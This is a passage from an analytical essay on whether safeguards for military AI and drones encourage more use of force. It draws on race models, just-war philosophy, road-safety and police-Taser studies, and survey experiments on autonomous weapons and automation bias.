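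Which case applies depends largely on how hostile the rivals are. Bitter rivals are more likely to be deploying their most dangerous systems already, so making those systems safer is more likely to help. The Pentagon rushed to adopt AI in 2026, after it had stopped promising safety, which suggests that the United States may be closer to this case than to that of a cautious state waiting for better safeguards.

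### When safety slows a state down

In the race above, safety advances come from outside. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), each state chooses its own safety level *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety reduces performance, so a state with capability *x* competes with a performance of *x* − *s*. The winner deploys the technology and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

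States are more tempted to cut corners on safety when a small lead is more likely to decide the race. If the outcome depends mostly on luck, giving up safety gains little and both states stay careful. If the better performer always wins and each state knows the other's capability, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.9 and a lead of 0.45, it chooses 0.5 and runs a 50 per cent risk of disaster. With a lead of only 0.09, it chooses 0.1 and the risk is 90 per cent.

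Knowing a rival's capability can therefore increase the danger, because two states that discover they are close will both cut corners on safety. When the race is less decisive, the same knowledge usually helps, since a state that learns it is far behind competes less. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the 1950s missile race as a case of harmful secrecy. The Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind, but by 1961 the United States had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The example shows a state racing because of a mistaken belief, but missile counts measure only speed, so they can't establish whether engineers neglected safety.

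Hegseth's January strategy assumed that safety reduces speed and that a small delay could be decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid progress may increase risk unnecessarily. Sullivan, by contrast, thought that safety would make the armed forces faster, a possibility this model excludes by assumption. Sullivan is plainly right about some safeguards. Software that stops a drone from attacking a bus also saves a munition for a tank, so it improves both safety and performance. Requiring an officer to approve every shot is closer to the trade-off in the model.

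*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race that is already fast, in which three companies compete to build AI that outperforms top human experts and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Making every company spend a quarter of its computing power on safety research, instead of a twentieth, cuts that chance to 53.6 per cent. A shared rule on how much the companies put into making their AI more capable cuts it to 4.1 per cent. The inputs are assumptions, and the model covers companies rather than armies, but the comparison suggests that safety measures can help in a race, though much less than slowing it would.

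### The race as an experiment

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. Their main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 people from 172 pairs, recruited online. Each person ran an imaginary company competing against one other. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round.

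Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, while a single round paid 0.6 to 2.4 units. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which that person had chosen Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

The researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, and that people's general taste for risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held up. They then searched the data for other patterns and found that people tended to copy their opponents. In the fullest analysis, an opponent's Unsafe choice raised the odds of an Unsafe choice in the next round by about 80 per cent.

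People who had fallen behind also chose Unsafe more often. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of switching to Unsafe by about a third. This result only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.048) in one of the four analyses that included race position, and in the two simplest of the four, the estimate had the opposite sign. The title's claim that falling behind "drives" unsafe development is therefore too strong, though Stafford and colleagues would expect this pattern from a capable laggard.

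The 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, is the closest the experiment comes to testing a safeguard. Its members seem to have chosen Unsafe somewhat more often than the other participants, by about a third of a standard deviation, although one caption in the paper gives the opposite direction. If they did, they offset some of the benefit of the lower risk, but far from all of it. To offset all of it, they would have had to choose Unsafe six times as often as the 60 per cent group, whose maximum risk was six times as high, and that group already chose Unsafe too often for this to be possible. The risk fell only on the player who took it, so the experiment can't show how people behave when somebody else would bear the harm.

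### Cheaper war and cleaner war

Most of these models treat a state as a single rational decision-maker, but in practice the people who decide on war seldom fight in it. Jeff McMahan (2012), in *Foreword to Killing by Remote Control*, observes that remote weapons appeal to democratic leaders because citizens don't want to die, or lose their children, for aims that may not be worth it. If citizens no longer fear those losses, leaders have one fewer reason to avoid war.

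Scholars often cite the law professor Paul Kahn in this debate, but he writes mainly about the right to kill. In *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002), Kahn starts from the idea that soldiers on both sides are morally innocent, since they don't choose their wars. They may kill each other only because each is defending himself against the other. A drone operator thousands of miles away is in no danger and so can't claim self-defence. Kahn concludes that riskless war must become a kind of policing, with stricter rules and different institutions to control the decision to use force. Only the point about institutions bears directly on how readily states fight, since they would have to restrain leaders who are no longer held back by fear for their own soldiers.

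In *Super Soldiers and Technological Asymmetry*, Simpson (2015) extends the paradox beyond robots to technologies that enhance human soldiers so much that a weaker enemy can't threaten them.

McMahan rejects Kahn's premise because it would rule out too much. Soldiers sent to stop a genocide abroad are in no danger until they arrive. If only self-defence could justify killing, they would have to wait for the killers to attack them, and the killers could stop them from ever acting by leaving them alone. McMahan thinks the justice of the cause must matter, and that riskless weapons are good when the soldiers using them fight for a just cause.

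In *Humane* (2021), the historian Samuel Moyn makes a different argument, about war that is less brutal for everyone. After 2001, American lawyers and activists fought against torture, abusive detention and civilian deaths. Moyn argues that their success helped make the war on terror more acceptable and so let it continue without an obvious end. The worry goes back at least to Leo Tolstoy, who feared that softening war would prolong it. Moyn wants people who object to a war's abuses to object to the war too, but he doesn't want war to be crueller.

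Moyn's argument applies more directly to military AI safeguards than the argument about soldiers' lives does, because targeting limits, legal review and civilian-detection software are the kind of humane improvements Moyn has in mind. The weak point in Moyn's argument is that nobody can test whether the war on terror would have ended sooner with more torture, and brutal wars have also lasted for decades.

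### The duty to protect, and the just war

The philosopher Bradley Strawser argued in 2010 that commanders have a duty to use drones. He reasoned that an officer who orders a soldier to do something good shouldn't expose that soldier to a deadly risk that doesn't help achieve it. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) explains that Strawser sees drones as the latest step in a long history of moving fighters farther from the enemy to protect them. Anyone who objects to drones because they create this distance should also have doubts about long-range artillery.

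This puts critics in an awkward position, because keeping soldiers in danger so that politicians will hesitate means using the soldiers' lives to restrain their own government. Similarly, few people would refuse a police officer a protective vest because it might encourage the chief to order more raids.

But the argument for Strawser's duty holds only if the war is just, according to *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022). It also holds only if other things are equal, and they aren't if the safer method shifts the danger to civilians or leads to wars that shouldn't happen. Strawser shows what a commander owes to soldiers in a just war, but leaves open whether the government should have acquired a weapon that also makes unjust wars easier.

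Zack Beauchamp and Julian Savulescu accept that drones may make war more likely but argue that this isn't necessarily bad. Di Nucci sets out their reasoning in *Drones and the Threshold for Waging War*. Drones reduce a state's own casualties, which makes it more willing to fight, and some of the wars it then fights will be humanitarian interventions. Beauchamp and Savulescu argue that fear of casualties helped keep the Clinton administration out of Rwanda in 1994, and that it made the 1999 Kosovo intervention less effective at preventing atrocities and more dangerous to civilians. On this view, a lower barrier to using force would have saved lives in both places.

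Di Nucci agrees that a lower threshold for using force can do good, but asks whether the extra interventions would make up for the other wars it allows. Di Nucci also doubts that casualties are the main barrier. When President Obama defended drone strikes in 2013, he warned that sending troops could make Americans look like an occupying army and set off an international crisis. Drone operations are also harder for journalists to report on. If drones make force easier to use for these reasons, protecting soldiers explains less of the effect than both sides assume, and the comparison with Rwanda is less relevant.

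### How often states judge rightly

Part of this disagreement is about how well governments choose their wars. Suppose a lower threshold for going to war leads to some additional wars, and a just war saves as many lives, on balance, as an unjust war takes. The lower threshold then does good if more than half of the additional wars are just. If an unjust war takes three times as many lives as a just war saves, more than three-quarters of them must be just. Even if Beauchamp and Savulescu are right about Rwanda, they could therefore be wrong about the overall effect of a lower threshold.

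A government's record in past wars is an imperfect guide, because the additional wars are the ones that leaders previously thought weren't worth their own soldiers' lives. These include rescues of foreigners, in which the rescuing state has little at stake, and strikes that leaders order because they are low-risk and look decisive.

Even a government with perfect judgment would have to consider who else gets the weapons. McMahan points out that riskless weapons may also embolden aggressors, who no longer have to fear losing their own troops. Good judgment also wouldn't answer Kahn's objection that killing without risk needs a new justification even when the cause is good.

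McMahan also describes a barrier to unjust war that accurate autonomous weapons could remove. Until recently, a government that wanted to fight such a war had to persuade many people to take part, and some might refuse. Nuclear weapons need fewer people but are too destructive to be tempting. Weapons that launch themselves and pick targets fairly carefully would let a small group wage war without soldiers' consent. Their ability to spare civilians is part of the danger because it makes an unjust war a more realistic option.

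That ability might not last in combat. McMahan imagines a robot that recognises enemy fighters by certain markers and holds its fire against everyone else. Enemy soldiers would remove the markers, and the robot would stop shooting. Its owners would then have to either accept a weapon that no longer works or reprogram it to be less careful.

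## Studies of risk compensation in civilian life

The owners of McMahan's imaginary robot would give up some safety to regain some performance. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that ordinary drivers make a similar trade whenever their cars become safer. Researchers have since tested the idea on seat belts, brakes, bicycle helmets and police weapons, and some have estimated how much of the added safety people trade away, which theorists can only assume.

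### Peltzman's study of car-safety rules

The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) reports that in the mid to late 1960s the US government required carmakers to fit seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, tougher windscreens, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without such devices. By the break-even formula, a 20 per cent rise in dangerous driving would cancel that benefit.

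Peltzman estimated how many people would have died without the rules. He fitted an equation to national death rates from 1947 to 1965, using factors such as income, alcohol consumption, traffic speed and the share of young people in the population. He then projected it forward to 1972 and compared the projection with the actual deaths. The total was about what the equation predicted. Fewer people had died inside cars, but more pedestrians and motorcyclists had. Peltzman concluded that the offset was "virtually complete".

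His explanation was that drivers choose a level of "driving intensity", meaning speed, thrills and saved time, and accept more risk to get more of it. LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, a textbook chapter, presents a small model of this in which driving intensity (*I*) equals the quality of the safety features (*S*) times the risk of an accident (*R*). In the simplest version, the driver picks the risk that maximises (1 − *R*) × *I*, which equals *S* × *R*(1 − *R*). Since *S* only multiplies the expression, the best choice of *R* is one-half for any value of *S*. If engineers double *S*, the driver doubles the intensity and is as likely to crash as before.

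That result depends on the driver's tastes. Suppose extra intensity soon loses its appeal, and the driver instead minimises *R* + 1/*I*, with risk in arbitrary units. The best choice is then *R* = 1/√*S*. Doubling *S* cuts the risk by 29 per cent instead of the 50 per cent an engineer would expect, so the driver's response offsets 41 per cent of the expected reduction. In theory, therefore, almost any answer is possible, as the textbook acknowledges.

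Critics challenged Peltzman's data and equation. Robertson's *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977) cited other studies in which belts and federal standards had substantially reduced deaths among car occupants in crashes. Peltzman agreed that occupants had gained, so this does not refute him. His evidence from deaths outside the car is more doubtful. Motorcycling was booming in those years, so some of the extra deaths may reflect extra motorcycles. Peltzman's comparisons between states also did not show a shift of deaths from occupants to pedestrians, although the trend over time did.

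*Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation* (Graham and Garber, 1984) found that reasonable changes to Peltzman's equation could alter its result considerably. The paper's own analysis suggested that the safety standards had saved tens of thousands of lives in the 1970s. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated the basic model on richer data and found little or no sign of offsetting. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) did find some, but the engineering benefit appeared to far outweigh it.

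Peltzman has since called the study "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it. He still defends the question, and in *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* he says that his critics accept that some offsetting happens but disagree about how much.

### Belts, brakes and helmets

A stronger test came from American seat-belt laws. Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, gathered figures on belt use and road deaths for every state and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. All except New Hampshire had passed a belt law by the end of that period, at different times. A driver's belt doesn't protect pedestrians, so if more pedestrians die when more drivers buckle up, careless driving is a likely cause.

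Cohen and Einav found no clear evidence that wearing seat belts increases deaths outside cars. A simple comparison seems to support Peltzman, because places with higher belt use also had more of these deaths, but people may buckle up because their roads are dangerous. To deal with this, Cohen and Einav compared each state with itself over time and used only the changes in belt use that the laws produced. A 10 per cent rise in belt use reduced deaths among occupants by about 1.3 per cent. The estimated effect on deaths outside cars was a fall of 0.4 per cent, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

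A result "indistinguishable from zero" does not rule out some harm. At the unfavourable end of the margin of error, the same rise in belt use would increase deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists by about 2 per cent. Roughly 5,000 of them and 35,000 car occupants died each year, so in that case the laws would have killed about 100 people outside cars for every 465 occupants they saved.

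In one version of Cohen and Einav's analysis, states that began with a strict law, which let police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt, had about 9 per cent more deaths outside cars than expected. This didn't fit their other results, and they could not explain it. Anderson, Liang and Sabia repeated the study in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (2022) and extended it to 2019. With the longer data, the effect was no longer statistically significant. They found that strict laws cut occupant deaths by 5 to 9 per cent and mostly found no effect on other people. But when they gave populous states more weight, three of their four estimates linked a switch from a weak law to a strict one with more deaths outside cars.

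Some drivers clearly do compensate. The trade magazine ISHN describes a Dutch experiment in which researchers asked people who normally never wore seat belts to wear them. With belts on, they drove faster, followed other cars more closely and braked later. There may have been too few such people, or their driving may have changed too little, for the effect to show up in national death figures.

Anti-lock brakes are the best-known case of a safety benefit that seems to vanish. They stop the wheels from locking, so a driver can steer while braking hard. One forecast was that fitting them to every German car would cut severe crashes by 10 to 15 per cent. In the early 1980s, researchers randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cabs with or without anti-lock brakes and counted accidents for three years. The two groups had different kinds of crashes but did not differ in how often they crashed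 overall, which, taken at face value, implies an offset of about 100 per cent.

The psychologist Gerald Wilde, who believed that people adjust their driving to keep a fixed level of risk, describes the trial in *Target Risk*. Observers found that drivers with the new brakes cornered more sharply and kept to their lane less accurately. The company recorded 747 accidents in the three years. If each group had about half of them, chance alone could have moved the ratio between the groups by about 14 per cent either way, so the trial could have missed a real benefit of 5 or even 10 per cent.

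Even strong risk compensation did not cancel the benefit of a safeguard in motor racing, where drivers have every reason to take more risks when they are better protected. The Fraser Institute cites a 2010 study of the American NASCAR series, in which compulsory head-and-neck restraints almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers while accidents per race went up.

The research on bicycle helmets is larger but weaker. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies. Eighteen did not support the idea that helmets make cyclists take more risks, two supported it and three were mixed. In ten studies, cyclists with helmets behaved more safely than those without. The review gives no overall offset because the studies measured things as different as speed, drinking and traffic violations.

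Most of these studies compared cyclists who choose to wear helmets with cyclists who don't. Careful people are more likely to wear one, which could hide a modest increase in risk-taking once the helmet is on. Only three studies measured how the same cyclist's behaviour changed. Two of them, in Norway, found that regular helmet users rode more slowly without their helmets, while people who did not usually wear one rode no differently with one on. The Norwegian researchers counted this as evidence for compensation, but Esmaeilikia and colleagues counted it as evidence against, because slowing down without a helmet isn't the same as speeding up after starting to wear one. Their reading is strict, though the lack of any change among people who did not usually wear helmets favours it.

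One of the two supportive studies tested helmets in a computer game rather than in cycling. People who wore a helmet while inflating a balloon on a screen took more risks than people who wore a baseball cap, although the helmet could not protect them from anything in the game. If that result is sound, a safeguard can encourage risks it does nothing to reduce. However, the result comes from a single experiment, and the same British laboratory produced the other supportive paper.

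Studies of civilian life usually find partial compensation or none, and rarely find that riskier behavior cancels the whole safety benefit. In *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, however, Maheshri and Winston (2026) argue that most road-safety research can't detect compensation, because it uses crash tests, in which nobody is driving, or police reports, which record only the trips that ended in a crash. They also cite their own earlier work, in which riskier driving appeared to offset the benefits of early airbags and anti-lock brakes. Their criticism applies much less to Cohen and Einav, who used total deaths in each state.

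A defence ministry could easily make the same mistake by studying only the strikes that took place. Its analysts could learn how many civilians die per strike, but not whether the safeguard led commanders to order strikes they would otherwise have declined.

### Hedlund's four conditions

A proposal by James Hedlund, an American road-safety specialist, may explain why drivers respond to anti-lock brakes but hardly at all to seat belts. In 2000 he suggested that people are likely to compensate for a safety measure when they notice it, it affects them, they have a motive to change their behaviour, and they are free to change it. Drivers can feel anti-lock brakes working and use them to arrive sooner, whereas a stronger door frame gives them little to notice.

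Three kinds of people decide how armed forces use a safer weapon, and they meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Condition | Ministry | Commander | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices the safeguard | Yes, officials buy it and announce it | Usually, through briefings and casualty estimates | Only if it appears on the screen |
| Is affected by it | Less political and legal risk | Less blame for civilian deaths, and fewer losses if machines replace soldiers | Often little change in personal danger |
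| Has a motive to change | Rivals to keep up with, a war to win | Pressure to hit more targets | Tiredness and a heavy workload |
| Is free to change | Widely, within the law and the budget | Within the rules of engagement | Hardly, except by checking less carefully |

On this reasoning, ministries and commanders are more likely than operators to respond to a safeguard by using the system more. An operator who trusts the safeguard is more likely to pay less attention instead. The safeguards that officials advertise are also the most likely to speed up deployment, because a safeguard can't reassure legislators who don't know about it.

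The conditions also suggest ways to limit risk compensation. Software that silently blocks strikes on listed hospitals is less noticeable to a commander than a printed estimate of civilian deaths. But commanders need to know what their weapons will and won't do, so secrecy has a drawback. A fixed limit on where a weapon may operate acts on the fourth condition, because it removes commanders' freedom to use the weapon somewhere riskier. Hedlund's list is a rule of thumb from research on injuries, so these predictions need checking against military evidence.

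### Police Tasers

Tasers, which disable people with an electric shock, are closer to the military case because police forces usually adopt them as a less harmful alternative to guns and batons, and people other than the officers bear most of the harm. A Taser may save a life when an officer uses it instead of a gun, but it adds an injury when the officer would otherwise have only talked to the person.

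*The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force* (2018), by Bocar Ba and Jeffrey Grogger, examines what happened after the Chicago Police Department began issuing Tasers to patrol officers in March 2010. Until then, the department had largely restricted them to sergeants. At first, Taser use rose sharply and replaced little other force, so total force went up. After the department retrained its officers, they more often used Tasers in place of other force, both milder and more severe. Fewer officers were injured. The number and rate of civilian injuries did not change, and Ba and Grogger found no evidence that officers fired their guns less.

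In the Chicago study, neither the civilian injury rate nor the total number of civilian injuries changed, so there was no measurable benefit to civilians for the extra use to cancel. If more frequent use of force had completely offset a safety gain for civilians, the injury rate would have fallen while the total stayed the same. The safety improvement went to the officers, who chose when to use the weapon.

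*The "Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect"* (2019), by Barak Ariel and colleagues, reports a year-long randomised trial with the City of London Police. Officers on shifts with visible Tasers used force 48 per cent more often than those on shifts without them, but fired the Tasers only twice. "Force" here includes handcuffing and restraint, so serious harm did not necessarily rise by 48 per cent. The researchers suspected that the sight of a weapon made suspects more aggressive. If so, force can rise even when officers feel no safer and do not want to use it more.

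Other police forces did better. John MacDonald and colleagues, in *The Effect of Less-Lethal Weapons on Injuries in Police Use-of-Force Events* (2009), examined more than 24,000 incidents in 12 American departments and found that injuries were less likely when officers used electric weapons. In two departments with figures from before and after adoption, monthly injuries to officers and suspects fell by 25 to 62 per cent. These monthly totals include injuries from any additional incidents in which officers used force. Other changes in those departments could explain part of the fall, but the fall is hard to reconcile with the claim that a gentler weapon always does more harm because officers use it more often.

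Adding a less harmful weapon can therefore increase the total use of force, as it did in Chicago until police officers were retrained with clearer guidance on when to use it. In equivalent military training, commanders would learn which older weapon the new one is supposed to replace.

### Radar, spare seals and pressure to produce

Organisations can take more risk even if no individual in them wants to. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that shipping companies used much of the benefit of radar to go faster. Captains of merchant ships without radar had to slow down in fog. Once captains could see other ships on a screen, owners who were paying for fuel and crew expected them to keep to schedule. Perrow wrote of "radar-assisted" collisions between ships that had detected each other.

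The liner *Andrea Doria* was travelling at about 22 knots in fog when the *Stockholm* struck it in 1956, killing 51 people. Both crews had been following the other ship on radar. An example like this can't tell us how much of radar's safety benefit is lost when ships sail faster, because nobody counts the collisions that radar prevented. But it does show that the person watching the screen may not be the one who decides how much of that benefit to trade for speed. Similarly, if software halves a targeting officer's error rate, headquarters may double the officer's daily quota.

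Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear safety, made a related argument about backups in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). A second guard or a spare part may make a system less reliable than expected, because managers may overcompensate by running it harder and the people involved may relax because someone else is also checking. A single cause can also make several backups fail together.

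The space shuttle *Challenger* is one of Sagan's examples. Two rubber rings sealed each joint of its booster rockets, the second as a backup for the first. Engineers warned in January 1986 that cold weather might stiffen the rubber. The second ring reassured managers, who launched in colder weather than on any earlier flight. The cold affected both rings, hot gas escaped, and seven astronauts died.

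The same thing could happen with human review. If two officers each independently miss 10 per cent of a targeting program's mistakes, only 1 per cent get past both, and strikes could increase tenfold before the harm returned to its level with one officer. But the two officers are probably looking at the same poor image. If the second misses half of what the first missed, 5 per cent get through. A commander who believes the figure is 1 per cent and triples the number of strikes then causes 50 per cent more wrongful strikes than there were with one officer.

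### Certificates and moral licensing

Besides making buyers less likely to ask questions, a certificate might encourage risk through moral licensing, in which people who have done something good feel freer to act badly afterwards. A ministry that has published its ethical principles and certified its drones might feel entitled to use the drones more freely, even if nobody thinks the certificate made them more accurate.

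In an early experiment, Benoît Monin and Dale Miller (2001) found that people who had been given a chance to reject sexist statements were later more willing to say that a job would suit a man better. Irene Blanken and colleagues (2015), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing*, combined 91 studies and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a person who has just shown some virtue would behave worse than a randomly chosen other person about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

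Journals prefer striking results, so studies that find no effect often go unpublished and the average published effect is too high. Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott (2019) corrected for this in *Has the Evidence for Moral Licensing Been Inflated by Publication Bias?* One method reduced the effect to 0.18, which lowers the 59 per cent to 55. Another reduced it to −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero and lowers the 59 per cent to 49.

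In an experiment closer to an institutional setting, the economists John List and Fatemeh Momeni hired more than 1,500 people for a short job and told some of them that the employer supported a charity. The number who shirked was at least a fifth higher among those told about the charity. This is better evidence than a questionnaire, but the workers were cheating an employer for small sums, whereas ordering a strike involves lawyers, superiors and people's lives.

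Moral licensing is therefore a weak basis for the claim that certificates lead to more use of force. Over-confidence explains the same behaviour with fewer assumptions, and it might be reduced by printing the measured error rate and the tested conditions on the certificate.

### When somebody else pays

Most of the civilian studies concern people who suffer from their own mistakes. A driver who compensates too much may die, and even one who hits a pedestrian risks injury, prison and a wrecked car. Those dangers may be why drivers offset so little of the benefit of seat belts by driving less carefully. The Munich taxi study gives this explanation some support. In the fourth year, according to Wilde, the company made drivers pay part of the repair costs and threatened to dismiss those with the worst records. Accidents fell sharply in cabs with and without anti-lock brakes.

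A state fighting abroad can shift much of the harm onto foreigners, which adds moral hazard to risk compensation. Suppose a government replaces raids that each kill one of its own soldiers and five civilians on average with drone strikes that each kill no soldiers and four civilians. Total civilian deaths will rise if the number of attacks increases by more than 25 per cent. If the government orders twenty strikes instead of ten raids, its own losses fall from ten to zero while civilian deaths rise from 50 to 80. The small offsets in the seat-belt studies are therefore a poor guide to what such a government would do.

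The prediction is different for a safeguard that protects only foreign civilians, such as software that recognises an ambulance. Such a safeguard could lead a government that cared nothing for those civilians to attack more often only if voters, lawyers or allies who objected to their deaths had been restraining it.

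## Survey experiments and wargames

Voters can restrain a government only while they object, so it matters whether a promise of safety changes their minds. Researchers test this with survey experiments, which randomly assign people to read different versions of a story. One group might read that an autonomous drone often hits the wrong people, and another that it seldom does. Because the assignment is random, a large difference between the groups' answers probably comes from what they read.

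A survey respondent who favors a weapon may want their country to own it, or may prefer it for an attack that is going ahead anyway. The use of force increases only if people also come to approve of attacks they would otherwise have opposed.

### Protecting troops and keeping up with rivals

In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that about 55 per cent of American adults opposed autonomous weapons. Most of the military personnel in the survey opposed them too, and people who were unsure leaned towards caution, as she recalled in *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). Campaigners for a ban cite such polls because the laws of war refer to the "dictates of public conscience".

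Michael Horowitz suspected that people's answers depended on what they imagined the weapons doing, so *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz, 2016) repeated a version of Carpenter's question with added details about the circumstances. Support among Americans was 41 per cent when the weapons were for attack and worked no better than the alternatives, and 61 per cent when they protected American soldiers and worked better, according to the review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025). Support also rose when people read that other countries or violent groups were developing the same weapons.

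This comparison changed two things at once, so it can't separate the appeal of protecting soldiers from the appeal of a weapon that works. Respondents were told that Americans would be safer but not that foreign civilians would be better off, and support still rose by 20 percentage points.

Carpenter objected to how Horowitz measured the public conscience. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz (2016) replied that opposition depends on context. For a treaty lawyer, the dispute is about which answer counts as people's real view. A ministry that wants public consent can focus on the finding that a few added facts increased public support.

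Public support for military AI can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a 2025 Gallup poll in which 48 per cent of Americans opposed developing AI weapons and 39 per cent supported it, but opinions changed when people imagined another country working on them. A government that can point to a rival may be able to do without promising safety, as Hegseth did in January 2026.

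### The effect of a lower error rate

In *Algorithmic Aversion*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) tested how people respond to information about the risk drones pose to civilians. In June 2022 they asked 999 Americans to imagine a UN-backed force fighting Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria. The commander suspects a village contains a training camp and must choose between a drone with a remote pilot and a drone whose software picks the target. All participants read that civilians might die by mistake. Some also read how often each kind of drone had mistaken civilians for insurgents in earlier operations.

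Without any accuracy figures, only 7 per cent preferred the autonomous drone. Stating that the two drones made equally many mistakes doubled the odds of choosing the autonomous one, which implies that its share rose to about 13 per cent. Stating that the piloted drone was modestly worse raised the odds another tenfold, which implies a share of about 61 per cent. A much bigger advantage in accuracy raised the implied share only to about 66 per cent, and that last rise could easily be due to chance.

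People therefore seem to have cared which drone was more accurate, but hardly at all by how much. If voters react this way to real weapons, a ministry can win nearly as much support with a modest safeguard as with an excellent one. But it takes a much smaller increase in use to cancel the benefit of the modest safeguard.

The participants could not check the figures, so a false error rate would presumably have persuaded them as much as a true one. They also heard no opposing view. In a real debate, critics would dispute the error rate, and it would probably change fewer minds.

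Part of the initial resistance came from a belief that the autonomous drone would be less accurate. In a separate survey, 300 Americans guessed that the autonomous drone would have a 55 per cent risk of misidentifying its target, against 37 per cent for the piloted one. But even people who thought the risks were about equal tended to prefer the human pilot.

Rosendorf and colleagues also tested whether a promise of accountability would make people more likely to choose an autonomous drone. One group read that the risks were equal and that officers in the chain of command would be held accountable for unlawful deaths. This group was no more likely to choose the autonomous drone than people who read only that the risks were equal. In another survey, most American respondents thought it would be harder to hold someone accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but this belief did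 not predict which drone they chose.

This result fits poorly with the idea that lofty principles reduce public opposition. "Responsible" was one of the five adjectives in the Pentagon's principles, and a similar promise had no measurable effect in this experiment, while a favourable error rate had a very large one. Principles may still reassure lawyers, allies or company staff, who were not among its subjects.

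A month later the researchers questioned 836 of the same people about human dignity. Those who cared most about it were less likely to choose the autonomous drone, but many of them seem to have put that concern aside when the autonomous drone was slightly more accurate.

The effect also appears outside the United States. In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about targeting risks changed opinions in much the same way in all four countries, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*. Support was higher overall in China. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

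### Choosing a weapon and choosing to fight

Respondents in the Boko Haram scenario could not call off the attack, so those who switched to the more accurate drone were recommending the option that would kill fewer civilians. Their answers support adopting safer weapons at least as much as they support the suspicion that safety claims are dangerous.

To test whether safeguards make people accept more force, an experiment would need a third option of not attacking. Researchers could then lower the stated error rate and count how many people switched from "no attack" to "attack". That count would roughly show how much extra force the safeguard made acceptable, at least to the public. If most people who switched moved from one drone to the other, the drone with the safeguard would mostly be replacing a worse one. I know of no published experiment on autonomous weapons that does this.

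Research on ordinary drones comes closer, although it mostly varies who is at risk rather than how accurate the weapon is. Walsh and Schulzke ran survey experiments on whether drones make Americans more willing to support force, and their book *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* describes the effects as "important but nuanced". Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022) cites the book among studies that found the American public more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. Other scholars have found the same preference among presidents and national security officials.

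The preference may be weaker elsewhere. *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes* (Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein, 2025) extended Walsh and Schulzke's work to Italy, Poland and Germany and found that the risk to soldiers' lives did not significantly affect support for a strike. McMahan's argument that citizens resist war because they fear losing their own children implies that it should. Perhaps Europeans weigh such losses differently, or perhaps hypothetical deaths in a survey don't provoke much fear.

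### Does human review catch the machine's mistakes?

In a 2015 survey by the Open Roboethics Institute, 71 per cent of respondents preferred that their country fight with remotely operated weapons instead of autonomous ones. But human control may reassure people less about accuracy than officials hope. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) ran three experiments on a representative American sample and varied how much the machine decided. This had little effect on whether people thought the system was reliable, but the more the machine decided, the less they blamed the drone's operator for killing civilians by mistake. Adding a human therefore seems to give the public someone to blame, which fits Green's complaint that clerks are held responsible for software that others bought.

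Whether the human catches errors depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice more than it deserves. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, measured it among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each person had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An AI program or a human analyst then gave advice, and the person could change their answer. Each person completed ten rounds, some without advice.

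The experiment also included a label much like a certificate. Some people read that their adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", and others that it was still being tested. The label did not indicate whether the advice was right, because the researchers decided that at random. People still changed their answers about 1.7 percentage points more often for the "tested" program. The label had a larger effect on people who already trusted AI.

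The chance of changing an answer after advice from the program also varied with experience in AI. It was an estimated 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. Deferring to the program could be reasonable, since people got only about 53 per cent right in the practice rounds, barely better than chance.

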